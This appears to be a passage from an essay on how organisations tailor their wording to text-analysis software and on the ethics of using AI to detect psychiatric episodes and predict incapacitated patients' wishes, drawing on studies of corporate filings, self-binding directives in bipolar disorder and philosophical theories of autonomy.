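Companies know that software reads their reports. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) studied downloads of filings from the website of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American public companies. It counted a visitor as a machine if the visitor downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day. Machine downloads grew from about 361,000 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. Companies that could expect more machine downloads wrote reports that were easier for software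 to process.

That is harmless, and even helpful, but the companies also changed their tone. In 2011, two finance researchers, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald, published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and many investors built it into their software. Before then, companies with many machine readers and those with few had followed similar trends in their use of these words. Afterwards, those with many cut back more. They did not cut back in the same way on negative words from an older, general-purpose list. If they had just had better news to report, both kinds of word should have declined.

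Cao's summary of the published version describes a similar change after 2018, when Google released BERT, a language model that analysts use to judge tone. The effect was stronger among companies that needed outside funding and among those that faced less risk of being sued. Managers at companies with many machine readers also sounded more positive and excited on earnings calls, according to voice-analysis software.

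A company can improve its short-termism score, the ratio of short-term to long-term words, without changing its plans. If executives use 60 short-term words and 40 long-term ones, the score is 1.5. If they replace ten of the short-term words with long-term ones, it falls to 1. Brochet and colleagues recognised that a short-sighted company might use long-term language without meaning it. Their transcripts end in 2008, before the 2011 word list.

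Baker and colleagues' measure is harder to game in this way. A company that adds diversity words to impress a rating agency widens the gap between what it says about diversity and how diverse its workforce is, which worsens its score. But if the measure became popular, a company could improve its score by saying less about diversity without changing its hiring.

A language model that considers a passage's meaning is harder to fool than a word list, but a company can test its drafts on the same model. Cao and colleagues cite reports that investor-relations departments already test drafts with software. The record of what a company has done is harder to change than its wording, because hiring people and replacing boilers cost money. A detector should therefore give the record more weight and flag a company for closer review when its wording changes but its record does not.

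### Who is watching whom

Paternalism is hardly an issue when investors or regulators use these tools on a company, because they want to protect other people from a false promise rather than protect the company from itself. A company also has a weaker claim to privacy than a person scrolling on her phone, because it published its statements to win customers and investment.

The main ethical risk is a false accusation, which could cost an honest company money. Better records would reduce that risk. Bloomberg Law's *CEOs Touting Diversity May See Big Benefits Even Without Action* (2023) quotes David Larcker, one of Baker's co-authors, who says it is hard to debate the issue "unless companies disclose what they really look like". Even an accurate finding may have little legal effect. Baker and colleagues report that American courts have dismissed nearly all lawsuits over broken diversity commitments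 because they considered the statements corporate puffery.

A manager who uses similar software on staff is in a very different position. Suppose the insurance company has a language model read every claim and internal message, and it finds a clerk who writes that accuracy matters but pays the higher amount whenever she is unsure. Her words and conduct differ, but accuracy was the company's goal, and she may have endorsed it only because her boss was reading. The managers who could discipline her also wrote the pay rules that made overpaying sensible. Unlike a user of the Intent Assistant, she can't press Stop without risking her job.

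The same data could be used more fairly. If nearly every clerk overpays, the rules are probably the cause. Kerr advises managers to first find out what behaviour they currently reward, which they could do with pooled, anonymous records. Individual records would be useful later, if one clerk kept overpaying after the rules changed. That clerk should have a chance to explain why.

Employees will also tailor their writing to the software, as companies do. Another folly Kerr describes is hoping that staff will report bad news early while rewarding those who agree with the boss. If software scores messages for commitment to the company's values, staff will probably send more enthusiastic messages and voice their doubts only in private. Managers could then lose the warnings they most need. The reviews that Sull and his colleagues used are informative partly because employees could post them anonymously.

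The European Union's AI Act bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers. An employer therefore can't use AI to check whether a call-centre worker sounds as cheerful as the company advertises. The ban doesn't stop the employer from comparing what the worker types with the company's official values, though data protection law still applies.

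## Patients whose present wishes contradict their earlier ones

Some people with bipolar disorder ask others to hold them to their word, which the insurance clerk never did. The illness brings episodes of depression and mania. During mania, a person may hardly sleep, spend recklessly and feel better than ever. In a self-binding directive, a patient who is well asks doctors to treat her in a future episode even if she refuses at the time. It is a commitment device that other people enforce, if necessary by keeping her in hospital against her will.

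### Jessica's directive

Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026), in *Ulysses looks back*, describe what they believe is the first published case of someone using such a directive. "Jessica" is a widowed mother of two in her fifties who has lived with bipolar disorder for decades. Mania had harmed her career before, and she was about to start a new job.

Her document, completed in August 2021, set out when she would want doctors to assess her for compulsory admission, how they could tell that she had lost capacity (the ability to make decisions about her treatment), and what might happen if they did nothing. Her signs of mania included spending a lot of money, not sleeping and inviting "random people" into her life. She named drugs she would probably accept and warned against olanzapine, because it makes her gain weight and she stops taking it when she is manic.

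The team postponed one drafting meeting because Jessica was depressed and found it hard to imagine recovering. When she felt better, she added a note that her thinking had cleared, and a psychiatrist recorded that she had capacity.

When she later became manic, she endorsed the document at first. As the mania grew worse, she rejected it, saying she had written it while depressed and that her present wishes should count instead. Her argument was good because it was partly true, but there was evidence against it in the note and the psychiatrist's assessment. Doctors detained her. Almost a year later, after recovering, she said that professionals should follow the wishes she had expressed when well. She kept the self-binding clause and asked that police attend future assessments only if necessary.

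Approval after treatment is weak evidence on its own, because the treatment helps shape the person who approves. But Jessica had also asked for it beforehand, so she approved of it while well both before and after the episode. Hers is still a single case, which the researchers chose partly because it showed self-binding clearly and she was keen to tell her story. The system also nearly failed her, because she dealt with at least 13 health professionals during the crisis and only two of them used the document.

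### What the law allows and what patients think

According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a self-binding directive differs from an ordinary advance directive because patients can't revoke it in the circumstances it was written for. Few countries have laws written for self-binding directives. German law, for example, makes ordinary advance directives binding in mental healthcare but has no explicit rules for self-binding ones.

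The Netherlands does have such rules. In *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, Nauta and Meynen (2025) explain that a judge normally authorises compulsory care there. The judge must find that the patient has a mental disorder that creates a risk of harm, and that the treatment is proportionate and a last resort. The law explicitly aims to restore patients' autonomy as well as prevent harm. Critics call it a "bureaucratic monster", and getting approval for treatment based on a self-binding directive is still slow and complicated.

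In England and Wales, Jessica's directive was only a request. The Mental Health Act 2025 will give such requests more weight through advance choice documents. NHS Providers, which represents health service trusts, says clinicians will have to "have regard" to these documents and give a reason if they don't follow one. Rethink Mental Illness reports in *The Mental Health Act 2025* that the Act became law in December 2025 but that the government will phase in its main terms over ten years, starting in 2027 at the earliest.

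Most patients who have given an opinion like the idea of self-binding. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey of 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Self-binding was definitely or probably a good idea according to 77%, while 13% were neutral and 10% were against it. Among the 463 supporters who gave clear reasons, 89% said illness distorts their thinking. Among the 65 opponents who gave clear reasons, 40% said their thinking when unwell is still valid, and about half had practical worries, such as who would decide that an episode had begun.

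The 77% is probably too high for patients in general. Only 5.6% of the people on the charity's mailing list completed the survey or a parallel one for carers, and the question opened with the statement that "some people" think self-binding is a good idea. Its wording was also about respecting an earlier plan and didn't mention force. Still, many respondents knew what compulsory treatment involves. Doctors had detained 36% of the supporters at least once, compared with 25% of the opponents, so detention doesn't seem to have turned people against the idea.

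### Software that detects an episode

A directive is useful only if someone notices the episode in time. Researchers have proposed detecting episodes from a person's sleep, movement, phone use or speech. *A systematic exploration of digital biomarkers for the detection of depressive episodes* (2026) looked for measures that mark a depressive episode in 133 people with bipolar disorder. It used activity and sleep data, along with daily ratings of mood, energy and anxiety, over a median follow-up of 251 days. Smartphone studies have found promising patterns, but their predictions are not yet accurate enough for clinical use.

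As with gambling, false alarms could far outnumber real cases. If a detector gave a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days and Jessica became manic once every three years, she would have about 11 false alarms for every real episode. That many might be tolerable if each alarm sent her a message, but not if each sent a psychiatric team to her home.

Detecting an episode early also makes it harder to justify overriding her. Gergel and colleagues report that the main worry about self-binding directives is whether the patient has lost capacity when doctors apply one. The earlier the alarm, the more likely she can still decide for herself. Three nights of little sleep may be the start of mania, but a new job or a sick child can also keep her awake. The software could prompt someone to assess her, but a change in sleep can't show that she no longer understands her choices.

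### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Jessica had written down her wishes. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that most people never do, and those who do often fail to cover the situation that arises. Relatives then usually try to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that even close relatives are rarely right more than 68% of the time.

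In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor that would estimate someone's wishes from those of people with similar characteristics, such as age and religion. Critics objected that this treats a patient as a member of a group. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised version, the P4. It would further train a language model on material from or about the patient, such as emails, interviews and health records, to predict whether she would accept a particular treatment.

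No one has yet published a test of the full P4. In their 2026 reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp and colleagues say their detailed prototype is unfinished. Three simpler systems give some idea of what to expect.

The largest test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing. Three models predicted whether each participant would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best was right 70.6% of the time, and all three were more accurate than the participants' partners. But the models used survey data, not anyone's own writing. The 70.6% figure is also hard to judge without knowing how often always guessing the more common answer would be right.

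In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng reports that OpenAI's GPT-4, an older model, saw some of a patient's choices and predicted others with 70.5% accuracy. In one of her experiments, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* describes the same kind of experiment with 50 synthetic patients based on real choices about cancer care. A personalised predictor has to predict how individuals differ. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* that it remains unclear whether a model can do this, and that accuracy of about 70% came from data in which people's preferences were alike.

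*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure, 86.7%. Fifteen people in Singapore told an agent built on GPT-4o which activities and goals of care mattered to them and how much pain or expense they would accept for a longer life. They decided whether they would want resuscitation in five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. After each decision, they saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons. They agreed with the recommendation in 65 of 75 cases.

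In nine of those 65 cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person then agreed with it. The agent had matched people's initial decisions in only 56 cases, or 75%. Giving the most popular answer for each situation would have matched 53, although nobody could have known those answers beforehand. So the experiment offers little evidence that the agent learned much about individuals. The nine reversals may have been people-pleasing, or they may have been second thoughts that the participants would stand by, but nobody asked them again later.

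NUS Medicine's web page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, about a P4 now under development in Singapore, cites the 86.7% as "agreement between participants and the system". A doctor who mistook that figure for predictive accuracy would trust the system too much.

### Objections to the predictor

Any prediction about an incapacitated patient is hard to check because nobody can ask her what she wants. Earp and colleagues reply that a relative's guess is equally hard to check. They suggest testing predictors on people who can still answer, and comparing predictions with what patients say shortly before losing capacity and after recovering. People with bipolar disorder would be good candidates because many recover and can then say what they wanted.

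Another objection is that a correct guess isn't enough to respect someone's autonomy. The ethicists Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped develop the Swiss predictor, argued that a decision-maker must also understand the patient's personal reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that it helps to know whether a patient wants treatment even if nobody knows why. They add that a P4 could point to evidence, such as an email in which a patient said he would never want to be kept alive in the condition of a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke.

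The email would help just as much if an ordinary search had found it. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that doctors don't need a simulation of the patient if her records contain relevant evidence of her wishes, and that the simulation has too little to go on if they don't. This leaves out cases where a thousand messages each contain a faint hint, which a model might combine better than a person could. But relatives would also find it hardest to check the model's answer in these cases.

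A model with little evidence about a patient may default to what most people in its training data want. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem that better training could solve. It could still affect some groups more than others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of cultural differences and a history of mistrust, and that medical records often fail to capture the preferences of marginalised patients.

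Critics also doubt that people's online posts reflect what they really think. Earp and colleagues reply that patients may present a polished picture of themselves in formal care planning too, and that each person should say in advance which data a model may use. They also mention a proposal by Ballantyne and Style to let the model draft an advance directive while the patient can still correct it. This seems the best use of the technology, because the patient's approval turns a prediction into a stated preference. It would be wise to ask the patient again after a few weeks, as with a chatbot's account of someone's values.

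### Margo's earlier values and her present happiness

The P4 is designed to predict what a patient wanted when she was last autonomous. Even a perfect P4 would not settle whether those earlier wishes should outweigh her present ones. The best-known dispute about this concerns Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the medical student Andrew Firlik described in 1991. She painted the same shapes day after day and opened her mystery novel at a different place each time, but she seemed one of the happiest people he had met.

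In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had once signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. Suppose she now gets pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

Dworkin argued that respect for Margo's autonomy requires letting her die. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or a song, from critical interests, which come from people's convictions about what makes their life as a whole good. Margo may have thought that years of dementia would spoil a life built on independence. She can no longer form or revise such convictions, so in Dworkin's view her earlier decision still stands. He conceded that people might find it unforgivable to let such a cheerful woman die, but said that saving her would violate her autonomy.

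Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should give priority to the patient in front of them. Margo enjoys her life, and antibiotics would let her go on enjoying it. Many people take life a day at a time and don't much care whether their lives form a coherent story. People who sign advance directives often know little about dementia and may imagine it as constant misery. A healthy person who learns more can change her mind, but Margo can't reconsider her directive, even though her experience of dementia might have persuaded her that it was mistaken.

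Dresser's point about knowledge is strong in Margo's case and much weaker in Jessica's. Jessica had lived through mania several times and knew how it had harmed her. She would also recover and have to live with the consequences, so treatment served her interests and followed her earlier decision. Dworkin and Dresser could therefore both support treating Jessica, though Dresser would pay more attention to how frightening the treatment was. They disagree about Margo because she will never be able to look back on the decision.

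A detector built on Dworkin's view would report any refusal that departs from the last considered statement a person made while they still had capacity. One built on Dresser's view would look for present signs of pleasure, pain and fear, which a P4 trained on old emails could not detect. Earp and colleagues accept that an incapacitated patient's current attitudes may deserve consideration in their own right, but the P4 has no rule for weighing them against the patient's earlier ones.

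### Desires about desires

Some philosophers base a person's authority over her own life on how her desires fit together rather than on when she had them. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt described two addicts who both crave a drug and take it. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to stay clean but acts on a craving he rejects, while the willing addict is content with his craving. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to guide one's actions, and thought that having such volitions makes someone a person.

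Frankfurt's standard would be the desire the patient wants to act on. An addict's purchases can't reveal that desire, so a detector would need the addict's answers to direct questions or evidence of attempts to quit.

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is still just a desire. If the unwilling addict's wish to be free of his craving has authority, there must be some further reason for it, and adding a third level of desire only repeats the problem. Frankfurt answered that a person can identify with a desire decisively or, as he later put it, wholeheartedly. That doesn't help much with mania. At the height of an episode, Jessica may want to leave hospital, want that desire to determine what she does, and feel no doubt about it. A detector that relied on her second-order desires that day would detect no conflict. It would reach the opposite result only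 if it gave priority to her wishes from the days when she is well, as Dworkin does.

### A fully informed adviser

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If he knew everything relevant about his body and situation, and could imagine it all vividly, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. Railton holds that something is good for a person if this fully informed version of him would want his actual self to want it. Lonnie's informed self only advises him and needn't want any fluids for himself.

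A detector that followed Railton would compare what the patient asks for with what her informed self would recommend. The comparison is fairly easy when she has a fact wrong. If Jessica refused a drug because she had confused it with olanzapine, someone could tell her so and see whether she still refused it. The comparison is much harder when she doesn't know what a way of life feels like.

David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that nobody could hold all such knowledge at once. Someone who knows one kind of life from the inside may be unable to experience another as a person who had known nothing else would. Margo's adviser would have to know what it is like to enjoy each afternoon without remembering the morning, while also keeping in mind the career and books Margo has lost. Even if the adviser tried each life in turn and forgot it before trying the next,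 she would later have to recall the lives and compare them from some particular point of view.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati asked why anyone should defer to this adviser. What a person can appreciate depends on her character, so an adviser who could appreciate every possible life might have very different traits from Margo. The advice would then resemble that of a well-informed stranger. Infante and colleagues raised a related doubt about the rational chooser that some economists imagine inside each person.

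These objections matter a great deal for language models, because a model can easily write a fluent letter from a "fully informed Margo". Researchers can check a P4's predictions against the answers of people who still have capacity, but they have no fully informed people to check such a letter against. Railton's idea is useful in a more modest way, because doctors can correct a patient's mistakes, introduce her to others who have lived with the condition, and then ask her again.

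### When the action is wiser than the judgement

Dworkin, Frankfurt and Railton trust some form of reflection over what a person does in the moment. Nomy Arpaly disagrees in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), where she discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner. He resolves to turn Jim in, but when he meets men hunting for runaway slaves, he lies to protect Jim and then despises himself for being weak.

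By the usual definition, Huck shows weakness of will. Arpaly argues that he still deserves moral credit because he acts for a good reason that he can't put into words. Travelling with Jim has led Huck to see him as a person like himself, and this moves him to act. His official judgement comes from the slave-owning society that raised him. A detector that treated Huck's resolution as his true goal would classify his choice as a failure and might offer to help him keep the resolution next time.

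A patient's judgement can have the same fault. Suppose a man says he ought to refuse dialysis because a good father doesn't spend his children's inheritance on himself. He signs a refusal but keeps coming for treatment, ashamed of his weakness. His attendance may reflect what matters better than his principle does, since his children love him and would much rather have him than the money. He may also come because he fears death, and that fear is hardly a flaw.

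Arpaly's argument doesn't show that people's actions are usually better than their judgements. The student who watches videos until eleven probably isn't responding to any deep reason against studying, whereas Huck's action responds to something important about Jim. A detector that followed Arpaly would have to assess whether the judgement or the action responds better to the reasons there are, which would require it to apply its own moral assumptions about slavery, fatherhood and the value of life.

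An AI could collect some neutral evidence. If the man skips dialysis whenever his children are away and comes whenever he has promised to see them, love for them probably explains his behaviour better than fear does. But somebody would still have to judge whether that love is a better guide than his principle. Arpaly's theory is therefore most helpful to a person looking back on her own life, and most dangerous when built into a machine that can override her.

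### Who should decide

The patient has the best claim to decide which of her values count, because she has to live with the result and knows things about herself that nobody else does. Jessica said that professionals "need to follow the plan I wrote when I was well". The main argument against leaving it to the patient is that her wishes during an episode conflict with those she expressed when well. Not every patient rejects what she wanted while ill. Stephenson and colleagues note that some people value mania as part of who they are, and a directive shouldn't become something their doctors expect them to sign.

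Relatives can notice changes that a stranger would miss and can explain what an old remark meant. But they often wrongly predict what the patient would want and find the decision very stressful, and they may have an interest in the outcome, such as an inheritance or an end to exhausting care. Some patients also have no one to ask. Six of the 15 participants in the study by Sim and colleagues could not name a person they trusted with the role.

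Clinicians can assess capacity and act the same night. In Jessica's case, a psychiatrist who had read her words used them well. However, the same people would judge whether she is ill, whether her refusal counts and whether to treat her, which gives them a lot of power over someone who disagrees with them. Eleven of the 13 professionals she dealt with apparently never used her document. A duty to give reasons for departing from a patient's plan will help only if clinicians read the plan.

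A court is independent of the hospital and the family, and can make both explain themselves. But it is slow, and mania can cost someone her savings in a weekend. Nauta and Meynen report that the Dutch law has not yet reduced the use of coercion. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the idea of impaired decision-making capacity and has called for an end to all involuntary treatment. If the committee had its way, nobody could have carried out Jessica's own request.

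Developers have the weakest claim to decide, but they can end up deciding without anyone having chosen them. They set how many false alarms an episode detector gives and whether a P4 counts last month's messages for more than a letter from ten years ago. The argument for letting them make such choices is that software is available at any hour, applies the same rule to everyone and may be better than nothing for a patient with no relatives. But developers don't know the patient or answer to her, and one bad default could affect thousands of people. They also have a reason to quote the 86.7% figure instead of the 75%.

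The role can be divided, however. The patient could set the standard while she has capacity, a clinician could judge whether its conditions apply, and a court could hear her if she objects. Software could watch for the signs she had listed and show her directive to the people treating her, which would have fixed the worst failure in Jessica's care without predicting anything. The directive could also specify who receives an alert. She might want alerts to go to her for the first two nights without sleep, to a friend on the third, and to her psychiatrist only if the friend agreed that something was wrong.
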